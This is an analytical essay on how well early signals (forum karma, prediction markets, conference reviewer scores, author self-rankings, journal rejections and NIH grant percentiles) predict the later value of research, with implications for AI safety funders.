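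The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untouched one. By the end of the experiment, comments given a fake upvote had ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect overall, because they drew both extra downvotes and corrective upvotes. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that the site didn't sort comments by popularity. The upvoted comments therefore didn't gain from a better position on the page, whereas popular LessWrong posts do.

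It's harder to say why people voted differently. The fake votes led more people to vote, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users became more favourable, so some people's opinions seem to have changed. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". It's unknown which of these topics an AI safety forum most resembles.

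The results were somewhat different on Reddit, where votes do affect a post's position. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to tens of thousands of posts. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25%. One downvote lowered the final score by 5%. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect on the average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%, perhaps because downvotes pushed some comments out of view.

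LessWrong itself has been tested only on a very small scale. For *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern arranged in 2012 for 17 new posts to each get an early comment. A coin toss decided whether the comment began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", and a stock reason followed. A month later, the posts with an "Upvoted" comment averaged 44 karma and the others 21. One very popular post accounts for much of the gap, and a rank test gives a p-value of 0.11, or 0.20 without that post.

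An early vote that changes karma by 10–25% can't explain most differences between posts. Gwern's 17 posts, for example, ranged from 9 to 120 karma. The effect matters more near a threshold, since a 25% boost would take a post from 80 karma to a cutoff of 100. An early strong vote from a LessWrong veteran may also have a larger effect than the single-point votes in these experiments.

Herding can raise or lower the correlation between karma and the review. Lucky early votes add noise to karma, which should make it a worse predictor. But if inflated karma later influences review voters or has brought the post more readers, the luck affects both votes and can be mistaken for foresight.

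### Betting on the review

LessWrong also has prediction markets on the results of its review. When a post reaches 100 karma, a program opens a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on whether the post will finish in the review's top fifty. A "yes" share pays 100 units if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 implies a chance of about 30%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by moving it.

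Each market opens at 14%. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* (2025) explains that 364 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma, and fifty winners out of 364 is about 14%. Fifty out of all the year's posts would be about 1%. The 14% starting price is a little too high, because posts with less than 100 karma can also win.

Traders can use information that karma doesn't reflect. The same post describes betting against fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes and an announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death, which had many upvotes but were unlikely to do well in a vote on lasting value. Many of these markets had no traders and were still at exactly 14%.

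Even the busier markets are small. Among 40 that Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists, the median number of traders is eight. A Manifold market on a survey of technical AI safety research had only one trader, so its price of 24% reflects one person's opinion.

No one appears to have checked how accurate these markets are, though the prices and results are public. Two markets on posts from 2023 can be compared with the results. The market on a post about AI control, which covers ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, last traded at 95%, and the post came first. The market on a post about a disease in deer last traded at 44%, and the post isn't in the final ranking. Two cases are too few to show whether the markets are accurate, and the last prices may reflect trades made after the outcomes were fairly clear.

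We can't answer the question from Manifold's general record either. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports a Brier score of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for Metaculus, another forecasting site. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. But if 14% of the posts in the review markets won, someone who forecast 14% for every post would score about 0.12 without knowing anything about them. A useful test would compare the score of the prices a month after posting with that 0.12 and with the score of a forecast from early karma alone.

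### Markets on replication

Researchers have tested markets much more thoroughly on the different question of whether a published experiment will give the same result when another team repeats it. For *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues gave psychologists money to trade on studies that a large project was about to repeat. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of 41 studies, or 71%. Only 16 of the 41 replicated, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time.

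The markets did better in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018). Thirteen of the 21 experiments replicated, and the markets correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these two projects with two others. The markets correctly predicted the outcomes for 73% of the 103 findings, around half of which replicated, and prices correlated with outcomes at 0.58.

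Betting may add little accuracy. In the pooled data, the average answer to a simple survey of the same kind of experts correlated with outcomes at 0.56, almost as high as the market prices did. A funder could probably get most of the benefit of a market by asking a few dozen well-informed people for probabilities and averaging them.

A more recent project also repeated studies that traders expected to fail. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Leaving out the middle 17 makes the contrast look sharper than it would across all 41, but the results show that low prices helped identify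 studies that were less likely to replicate.

### Why importance is harder to forecast

A replication has a plan, a date and a rule for deciding the result, usually whether the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as before. The traders' opinions don't affect the result. Traders also have useful clues, since findings that only just reached significance the first time are less likely to replicate. When about half of the studies replicate, a hundred of them are enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

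There is no such rule for deciding whether research is important. If a vote decides the market, traders earn money by predicting how people will vote. The LessWrong trader who bet against jokes and obituaries also bet against a list of 45 project ideas from the safety lab Apollo Research, while calling it a good post for the right reader. The bet was sensible, but if a forum ranked its posts by market price, it would push work that is very useful to a few specialists down the page. Young proposes this kind of ranking, and *Forum ranking system prototype* (2022) tried it with essays in a contest.

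Prediction markets are also less useful when successes are rare and take years to confirm. Suppose traders can bet on whether a project will rank among the best 1% in five years, and the price implies a 2% chance. A trader who is certain that it won't can pay 98 cents now for a dollar in 2031, a return of about 0.4% a year. Few people would bother, so the price could stay at twice the right level for years. It would also take hundreds of such markets to produce a handful of winners.

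Narrower questions would work better. For the sandbagging test in the earlier example, traders could bet on whether an independent team will get the same detection rate, or whether the test will still work on models released a year later. Both questions have clear answers within a reasonable time, and both concern the sort of factual expectation that safety researchers often disagreed about in Baig and colleagues' experiment. A market could also ask whether any AI company will report using the test by 2029. That would be closer to measuring importance, but it would not count companies that used the test without reporting it.

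## Reviewer scores compared with later citations

Conference reviews offer a larger test of early judgment than forum votes or markets, because reviewers score thousands of papers a year and anyone can count the citations afterwards. Researchers have found correlations between scores and citations ranging from about zero to 0.57. These results differ mostly because the researchers included different papers and defined success differently.

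### Scores within the accepted pile

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) uses papers and scores from OpenReview, the website where ICLR, NeurIPS and many smaller events run their reviewing. It compares each accepted paper's average score with the logarithm of its citations per month, leaving out papers with no citations. The correlation was 0.193 across 15,002 papers. For single years, it was between 0.120 and 0.190 at ICLR from 2018 to 2023, and between 0.085 and 0.103 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. A correlation of 0.1 means that scores account for about 1% of the variation in citation rates.

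A mediocre paper on a popular topic may get more citations than an excellent one on an obscure topic, so Hoepner and colleagues also split the ICLR 2023 papers by field. The correlation between reviewer scores and citations ranged from -0.135 for machine learning in the sciences (59 papers) to 0.236 for deep learning (342 papers). But the groups are small, and differences this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the true correlation were the same in every field.

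*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) included rejected papers. It found a rank correlation of 0.46 between reviewer scores and citations per day across all ICLR 2020 submissions. The correlation was much lower within groups: 0.17 among papers accepted as posters, 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers, and about zero among the 155 papers chosen for talks.

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the 0.46 correlation to publicity, since accepted papers gain readers at the conference. Publicity probably matters, but the correlation within each group would be lower even without it, because scores vary less within a group than across all submissions. As with the 2014 NeurIPS papers, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers corresponds to about 0.30 among all submissions. So the scores' own predictive value could account for roughly two-thirds of the 0.46.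 The rest could come from publicity, or from merits that the area chairs noticed but the scores didn't reflect.

### A sample with a much stronger correlation

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found a far stronger connection for ICLR 2025. Among 126 papers, reviewers' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.568 with citations about 17 months later. The correlation was 0.430 among the 74 accepted papers and 0.408 among the 34 rejected ones; the other 18 had been withdrawn. Because the groups are small, the plausible ranges are wide, at about 0.22 to 0.60 for accepted papers and 0.08 to 0.66 for rejected ones.

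The sampling method explains much of the difference from earlier results. Huang and Zhou started with 232 submissions, taking 30 at each score level from 2 to 8 and every paper they could find at the rare levels of 1, 9 and 10. The scores in their sample therefore had a standard deviation of 2.16, compared with 1.16 among all 11,513 scored submissions. Their sample had a larger share of clearly weak and clearly strong papers than a real conference, where most papers are somewhere in the middle, and this wider range of scores tends to strengthen the correlation with citations.

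The next table puts the results on a common scale by estimating what each would imply for an ordinary pool of all submissions.

| Study and papers | Reported correlation | Implied for all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hoepner and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021–23, accepted | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Hoepner and colleagues, ICLR 2018–23, accepted | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Tran and colleagues, ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 | 0.30 |
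| Tran and colleagues, ICLR 2020, posters | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Huang and Zhou, ICLR 2025, all score levels | 0.57 | 0.35 |

*Rough estimates, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that conferences accept strictly by score. Conferences don't, so the estimates from accepted papers are probably somewhat high.*

On this scale, most of the conflict disappears. The ICLR estimates are close to one another and to the rough figure of 0.30 for NeurIPS in 2014. The estimates for accepted papers alone also conflict less. If their scores were spread as widely as the sampling method implies, 0.43 would shrink to about 0.26 among ordinary accepted papers, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.39. The ICLR figure of 0.15 from Hoepner and colleagues falls within that range.

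The time allowed for citations to accumulate seems to matter less. Huang and Zhou also counted citations after 12 months, and the two counts ranked the papers almost identically. In the data from Hoepner and colleagues, correlations are only slightly higher for ICLR papers from 2018 and 2019, which had years longer to gain citations, than for papers from 2023.

Incomplete citation records can greatly weaken the measured correlation between reviewer scores and citations. Huang and Zhou first used a source that listed 57% of the papers as uncited, and found a correlation of only 0.189. Better records put the uncited share at 8% on the same date. A researcher who repeats this kind of study should check the citation counts of a few dozen papers by hand before concluding that reviewers lack foresight.

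Huang and Zhou mainly wanted to test five ways of having a language model score papers from the title and abstract. None of the five tracked citations as well as the human scores did. The best, in which the model scored five papers together, had a correlation of 0.38 with citations. The correlation was still 0.30 after Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores, so the model's scores may reflect something about future citations that reviewers missed. The sample was 126 papers from one conference, and they present this as an idea to test further.

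### Papers that change the direction of research

A paper can collect many citations by slightly improving a popular method. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (July 2026) looked instead for papers that redirected later work, using 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The measure uses random walks along the citations between these papers to give each paper two positions, one based on the work it builds on and the other on the work that builds on it. The further apart the two positions are, the more the paper is supposed to have changed the direction of research.

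Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between this measure and reviewers' scores was -0.003. Accepted and rejected papers also had almost the same average on the measure. The sample is large enough to rule out a true correlation of even 0.05.

This result doesn't contradict the citation studies, because the measure correlates only 0.30 with citations per year. If, among accepted papers, scores correlated 0.15 with citations and had no other connection to the measure, the expected correlation between scores and the measure would be about 0.045 (0.15 × 0.30).

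The measure also misses some kinds of importance. It gives a paper a low value if the later papers that build on it stay close to the work that preceded it, no matter how many of those later papers there are. One award-winning paper on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, is only at the 26th percentile.

More seriously, the rankings are unstable. When Huang reran the calculation with different random starting points, the papers' ranks correlated at only 0.55 between runs. When the program generated the random walks differently, the new ranking resembled the old one no more than an unrelated ranking would. If a paper's rank depends this heavily on an arbitrary computing choice, reviewers could hardly have predicted it. The measure does contain some information, since it separates the most cited 2% of papers from the rest with an AUC of 0.83. But the near-zero correlation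 is weak evidence that reviewers can't recognise work that will change a field.

Another result from the same study agrees with the others. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those that had scored within half a point of the median for papers accepted that year had a median of about nine outside citations, compared with about five for papers with lower scores. Huang also reports that 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the study's matching, which found records for at least two-thirds of rejected submissions in the database Semantic Scholar, though some of those records may describe only the original submission.

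### Papers that divide reviewers

The most successful projects may be the ones that divide the judges, and averaging scores would hide that disagreement. Xie, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, found some support for this at ICLR, where papers whose reviewers disagreed more tended to receive more citations. Papers with higher scores also tended to receive more citations, but the correlation was too weak for one measure to replace the other.

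Popular topics may also explain that pattern, since they bring more citations whatever a paper's merits and may attract both enthusiastic and weary reviewers. Huang found no relation between disagreement and the measure of changed direction, though that measure may be too unstable to show one. A better test would compare papers on the same topic with the same average score, such as one with ratings of 6, 6 and 6 and another with 9, 6 and 3. If the papers that divided reviewers did better, funders would have a reason to set aside some money for proposals that one judge loves.

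### Authors as judges of their own work

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, studied how authors, who know their papers better than any reviewer does, rank their own submissions. On 26 January 2023, just after the submission deadline for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all 18,535 authors were emailed a survey in which those with several submissions were asked to rank them by perceived quality. 1,342 authors did so, and their rankings covered 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

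Su and colleagues then counted the citations each paper received from the opening of the conference in July 2023 to November 2024. They found reliable records for 1,527 papers. For each author, they compared the paper ranked first with the one ranked last. The top papers averaged 20 citations, about twice as many as the bottom ones. They also made the comparison separately for accepted and rejected papers, and repeated it using reviewers' scores to pick each author's best and worst paper.

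| Papers sorted by | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' first scores | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Reviewers' scores after authors replied | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

*Average citations over 16 months, from Su and colleagues.*

A few papers account for much of the twofold difference in average citations. The median accepted paper had eight citations if its author ranked it first and six if its author ranked it last. Among rejected papers, the medians were three and two. The most cited paper, which its authors ranked first, had 979 citations and alone adds at least 3.5 to the average of 27.4.

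Su and colleagues looked at those cases separately. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one of their authors, while 14 had the best review score among an author's submissions. An author with two papers has to rank one first, so random rankings would have put roughly half of the 22 first. Authors apparently did better than that, but these papers don't show that they beat the reviewers. Even if the two methods differed on only three papers, and authors were right about all three, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction a quarter of the time. Authors also made some large mistakes, with five of the 22 papers ranked last by at least one author.

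The averages are somewhat stronger evidence that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. Su and colleagues point out that the citation gap between top and bottom papers is statistically significant for authors' rankings but not for reviewers' scores. That difference in significance doesn't show that authors predict better, because two similar estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold. For accepted papers, the gap is 13.5 citations with authors' rankings and 7.9 with reviewers' final scores. Judging by the reported p-values, each gap has a standard error of about five, so the two are hard to tell apart. For rejected papers, the gaps are 6.1 and 0.8, with standard errors of about two, which is moderate evidence that authors knew something the reviewers didn't.

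#### Foresight or promotion

An author might rank a paper first because they foresee that it will matter, but their preference might also help make it matter, since authors choose which paper to present, which code to maintain and which line of work to continue.

Su and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. Authors had posted their top-ranked papers online only four days earlier on average than their bottom-ranked ones, so a head start doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held when they excluded self-citations. In the first two months after the conference opened, top-ranked papers already had more than twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones. Su and colleagues argue that publicity at the conference couldn't have produced those early citations, because new papers take months to write.

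These checks don't rule out other kinds of promotion. More than half of the submissions were online before authors saw their reviews, so authors could have given talks and posted about their favourites for months before the conference. Removing self-citations doesn't remove citations from friends and former students who heard about the paper from its author.

Some authors may also have known which of their papers people liked when they ranked them, because over a quarter of the submissions were online before the submission deadline. Their rankings would then partly reflect early success, not just foresight. Repeating the analysis with only the papers that appeared after the survey would remove this problem.

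Su and colleagues also counted stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like. Accepted papers that their authors had ranked first averaged 755 stars, and those ranked last averaged 347. Stars reflect use more closely than citations do, but they depend even more on the author's effort, since people rarely star code that nobody has documented or publicised.

A conference could run an experiment to test whether authors' rankings predict citations because authors judge their own papers well or because they promote their favorites more. It could collect the rankings, then pick one paper from each author at random for extra publicity. If top-ranked papers were still cited more when the bottom-ranked paper got the publicity, promotion would be a less likely explanation.

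#### Whether authors would stay honest

The 2023 rankings had no effect on which papers ICML accepted, so authors had little reason to lie. A ranking also prevents the simplest kind of exaggeration, because an author can't put every paper first. Su and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, under certain conditions, authors do best by ranking truthfully, but those conditions may not hold at a conference with a fixed acceptance cutoff.

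One method in that work, the isotonic mechanism, changes the review scores as little as possible to make them match the author's ranking of their own papers. Suppose an author has a strong paper that will score 7 and a weaker one that will score 5, and the conference accepts anything above 5.8. If the author ranks them honestly, the scores already match the ranking, and only the strong paper gets in. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, the smallest change that fits the false ranking gives both papers a 6, and both get in. The author needs to be fairly sure of the scores, since a mistake could get the strong paper rejected too, but authors who know they have one excellent paper would be tempted to try this.

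A conference could reduce authors' temptation to rank their papers dishonestly by using the rankings only to choose award winners or to decide which papers need another reviewer. Su and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that ICML 2026 would be the first to use self-rankings in its formal decisions. They had already collected rankings at ICML in 2024 and 2025. Comparing how well the rankings predict citations before and after the change would show whether authors became less honest, if the comparison accounts for any direct effect of the rankings on acceptance.

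Self-rankings don't show whether one author's best paper is better than another's, so a funder who gets a single proposal from each applicant can't use them. They could help when a researcher or mentor proposes several projects and the funder can support only one, which is common at fellowships where mentors offer a list of topics.

### Following rejected manuscripts

ICLR's public records show what happened to many rejected papers, but journals usually keep theirs private. In the best-known study to get around this, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) had access to the records of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*, in 2003 and 2004. The three journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals later published 757 of those (*Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows*, 2014).

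The journals' judgments generally matched later citations. Among both accepted and rejected manuscripts, those with lower reviewer scores received fewer citations. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review (desk rejections) also received fewer citations than those that reached reviewers. But the three journals also rejected the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without review.

The 14 misses are weaker evidence against the journals than they seem. The journals had accepted only about 7% of the articles that were eventually published, so they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time by choosing at random. The result does count against a strong ability to spot the very best work, because journals three times as likely to accept a top article as any other would have missed all 14 only about 4% of the time. The 12 desk rejections are unsurprising, since more than 70% of all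 the manuscripts received a desk rejection from at least one of the journals.

Bloom (2014) replied to the study in *Peer review and gatekeeping* as executive editor of *The BMJ*. Bloom pointed out that the journal's research editors look for work that could change medical practice and interest a broad readership, and don't try to predict citations. Bloom also distinguished between reviewers, who assess whether researchers did a study properly, and editors, who choose what suits their readers. On this view, most of the 14 misses were editors' decisions and are weak evidence about reviewers' judgment. A safety funder should draw the same distinction when it looks back at its rejections, because it may have rejected an application either for poor quality or for falling outside the fund's remit.

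Another difficulty in comparing accepted and rejected manuscripts is that an article in *The Lancet* gets citations partly because it is in *The Lancet*. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, addressed this by comparing articles within the same journal. They surveyed researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals and got usable histories for 10,580 manuscripts. When a rejected manuscript moved to a journal of similar standing, it received 16% fewer citations than the typical article that had gone straight to that journal. The first journal's editors had therefore recognised a real but modest weakness.

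Paine and Fox also report that only 3.8% of rejected papers received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. That figure makes editors' judgment look better than it was, because 78% of rejected manuscripts moved to journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often people cite a journal's recent articles. Of the rejected papers, 9.2% reached the top tenth by citations in the journals that eventually published them, close to the 10% expected of papers chosen at random.

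Journal prestige seems less able to explain the results in *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, which follows submissions to a specialist journal on computer simulation of societies. More than half of the rejected manuscripts later came out in journals with a higher impact factor. Even so, the rejected manuscripts that other journals published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the specialist journal's own articles. Some of that gap may arise because people who build such simulations read and cite the specialist journal.

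### Papers on AI safety

The closest figure for safety research comes from Hoepner and colleagues, who sorted ICLR 2023 papers by field. Their "Social Aspects of ML" field included AI safety along with subjects such as fairness and privacy. Among its 93 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewer scores and citation rates was 0.198, about the same as for the whole conference. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.39.

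Huang's study includes a cluster of 59 papers on safe reinforcement learning, meaning methods meant to keep a system from taking dangerous actions while it learns by trial and error. On average, these papers ranked nine percentile points higher for changing the direction of research than for review scores. Huang lists the topic among those that reviewers undervalue, but the difference is less than two standard errors, and among 113 topics, several gaps like that would be expected by chance.

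ICLR's public scores would allow a more direct test. Someone would first have to identify the safety papers, ideally without seeing their scores or citations. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 among accepted papers would take about 350 of them. Including rejected papers would raise the expected correlation to about 0.30, so 85 papers would be enough, provided the researcher could trace nearly all the rejected ones. Some of those will have become posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which a search of academic databases alone would miss.

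## Grant scores compared with later results

The best evidence on how well funders' scores predict later results comes from NIH, which has scored applications in broadly the same way for decades. Pier's team found that NIH panels often disagree about the same application, but their scores may still predict later results to some extent.

### From reviewers' scores to a funding decision

Each application goes to a panel of scientists called a study section. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members write critiques and score the application from 1 (best) to 9 for its likely overall impact. The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of the applications. Every member then votes, including those who wrote no critique, and the final score is the average vote.

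Some panels are more generous than others, so NIH converts many final scores into percentiles, which rank an application against others that the same panel reviewed. An application at the 5th percentile is in the best 5%. One of NIH's institutes then decides whether to fund the application. According to NIH (2025), about half of the institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff within which they funded most applications, though they could make exceptions on either side.

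NIH stopped relying on paylines in January 2026. In August it proposed hiding final scores and percentiles even from its own staff, who would learn only whether an application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. One reason it gave was the scores' "imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may fail to distinguish between applications ranked close together but still show an important difference between the top and bottom of the list.

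The ranking of the strongest applications matters more when there is less money to award. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, reports that the overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year. NIH used to fund virtually every application up to about the 9th percentile, but by then only those up to the 4th percentile were reliably funded.

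### What 137,000 grants produced

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared percentile scores with later results for 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. All were R01s, NIH's main grant for a single research project. Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those publications had received by 2013, and related patents.

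Grants with better scores had better results, but famous scientists might get good scores and many citations whatever they proposed. Li and Agha therefore compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, then controlled for what reviewers could have learned from an applicant's CV.

| Controls | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | -14.6% | -18.6% |
| Panel, year and institute | -8.8% | -19.6% |
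| The above, plus the applicant's publication record | -7.4% | -15.2% |
| The above, plus career stage, past grants, university and demographics | -7.3% | -14.8% |

*Difference in results for a score one standard deviation (about 10 percentile points) worse, from Li and Agha.*

About three-quarters of the link between grant scores and citations remained after controlling for applicants' CVs, so panels seem to know something that a count of past papers doesn't show. They may be judging the idea itself, but they may also know that an applicant runs a careful laboratory or has a promising result that isn't published yet.

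With the full controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. The relationship was steepest among the best scores. Grants near the top of the ranking produced about one more of these papers per 20 grants than grants near the 10th percentile, a large difference for papers this rare. Grants near the 20th percentile produced almost the same number as grants near the 30th.

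Li and Agha's result seems to differ from the 2014 NeurIPS result, where reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than the best ones. But Li and Agha studied only funded grants, so they couldn't test how well panels reject weak applications.

### The same data without the weaker scores

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to be funded today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Among these, percentiles accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations, and predicted which grants would get more than the median number of citations with an AUC of only 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

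Two smaller studies had already found no correlation between percentiles and productivity. One, described by Fang and colleagues, covered more than 400 grant renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences. The other, by Danthi and colleagues (2014), covered 1,492 grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and corrected for many other variables.

An AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. A study of 400 grants would miss a correlation that small more than half the time, so the smaller of these two studies provides little evidence. A study of 1,492 grants would usually detect it, which makes the result from Danthi and colleagues harder to dismiss. Scores may predict less well in some fields than in others.

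Range restriction explains much of why the two readings of the large data set differ. If scores follow a bell curve and their relationship to outcomes is the same at every level, a correlation of 0.09 among the top-scoring fifth of applications implies about 0.19 among all of them. Funding the top fifth instead of a random fifth would then improve the average outcome by 0.27 standard deviations. Funding only the better half of that fifth would add another 0.07, so most of the gain would come from identifying the strong applications rather than ranking them.

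But Fang and colleagues overstate their result when they call grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles indistinguishable. They tested whether each percentile differed from its neighbours. Their trend line falls by 9.6 citations per percentile point, but with roughly 5,000 grants at each point, the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 12 citations. The test would usually miss a decline of that size, even if it continued across the whole range.

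Small differences add up over many grants. Based on that trend line, the better-scoring half of these grants would average about 45 more citations each than a randomly chosen half, or roughly 15% more.

Some of the trend may not reflect reviewers' foresight, because a worse score may itself lower a project's output. Fang and colleagues cite a government report that 13% of the R01 grants funded in 2003–2007 had scores worse than the payline. Such grants tend to start later in the year, often with reduced budgets.

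### Novel proposals and expert reviewers

Citations can't show how a panel treats ideas that never get funded. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how evaluators score proposals by altering a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 (lowest) to 10, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals and didn't talk to one another.

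Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from an evaluator's expertise by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones (0.86 to 1.10, depending on the controls). Scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness must have caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws.

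They also simulated a ranking based only on each proposal's closest evaluator. Proposals moved by an average of 32 places out of 150. They call this "staggering", but it is less surprising given how noisy single scores are. By a rough calculation, replacing the average of 14 evaluators with any one of them would move proposals about as far.

More novel proposals also scored lower in the experiment, but the evidence for this is weaker. Boudreau and colleagues defined novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. With their main controls, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and when novelty was low, a small increase helped.

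Nobody can assign novelty at random, so this estimate depends on the controls. Without them, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The controlled estimate uses 689 scores, or about 50 proposals at 14 scores each, and the controls include separate terms for individual keywords. Together the controls explained almost as much of the variation in scores as knowing which proposal each score belonged to. Boudreau and colleagues find this reassuring because it leaves little variation for a hidden cause to explain. With so few proposals, it could also mean that the controls left very little from which to estimate the effect of novelty.

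### Bias or a fair estimate of risk

Even a large penalty for novelty wouldn't prove that reviewers were wrong. Novel projects may fail more often, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a lower average payoff. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reports that doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty, but a reviewer can reasonably expect even a feasible project to produce little.

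Reviewers can also estimate the chance of success correctly and still give a funder bad advice. Suppose a conventional project will almost certainly produce 10 units of value, while a novel one has a 5% chance of producing 300 and otherwise produces nothing. The novel project is worth 15 units on average, so a funder that wants the most value should pay for it, but a panel that scores projects by how likely they are to work will reject it.

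Averaging scores may add to the problem. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of how biomedical researchers would choose among proposals, argues that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In the medical school experiment, however, evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so reserving money for divisive proposals would not have helped the novel ones.

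In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined which grants NIH renewed, using more than 100,000 R01s from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways: extreme results, disruptiveness, a change from the investigator's earlier work, and distance from what others in the field were doing. They found that riskier grants were less likely to be renewed by every measure, and that the penalty was larger for new investigators. Some of these grants presumably failed, and declining to renew a failed project can be sensible. But a young scientist who expects the penalty has good reason to propose something safer next time.

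A better test of bias would compare novel and conventional projects that had the same score and the same funding. Reviewers had scored the novel projects too low if those projects later did better on average, and too high if they did worse. The comparison would have to measure the average value of the results, including rare large successes, not just the share of projects that worked.

### Drawing lots among good applications

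If panels can't rank strong applications well, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak applications and the funder chooses at random among some or all of the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH panels identify the best 20% of applications and let the agency choose among them at random or by its own priorities. Their companion article, *Research Funding*, argues for such a lottery at greater length.

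A lottery saves reviewers from making distinctions they make badly, and it stops reputation or personal taste from deciding close decisions. It also lets a funder measure the effect of a grant separately from the reviewers' ability to predict success, by following both the applicants who win the lottery and those who lose. About 125 applications, half of them funded, would be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation.

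The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores whatever the scores predict, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how wide a range of scores the lottery covers. On the trend line from Fang and colleagues, a lottery across the whole top 20% would lose about 45 citations per grant compared with funding the better half. If an agency with money for the top 10% instead funded everything up to the 8th percentile and drew lots for half of the applications between the 8th and the 12th, the expected loss would be only about two citations per grant. The case for a lottery is much stronger near the cutoff than at the top, where Li and Agha found that scores predicted best.

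Another objection to lotteries is that applicants may put less care into a proposal if passing the first screen is enough, or submit more proposals to get more tickets. Donors may also dislike having their money allocated at random. And a lottery can't help a novel proposal that reviewers have already screened out, so a lottery meant to support unusual work needs a lenient first screen.

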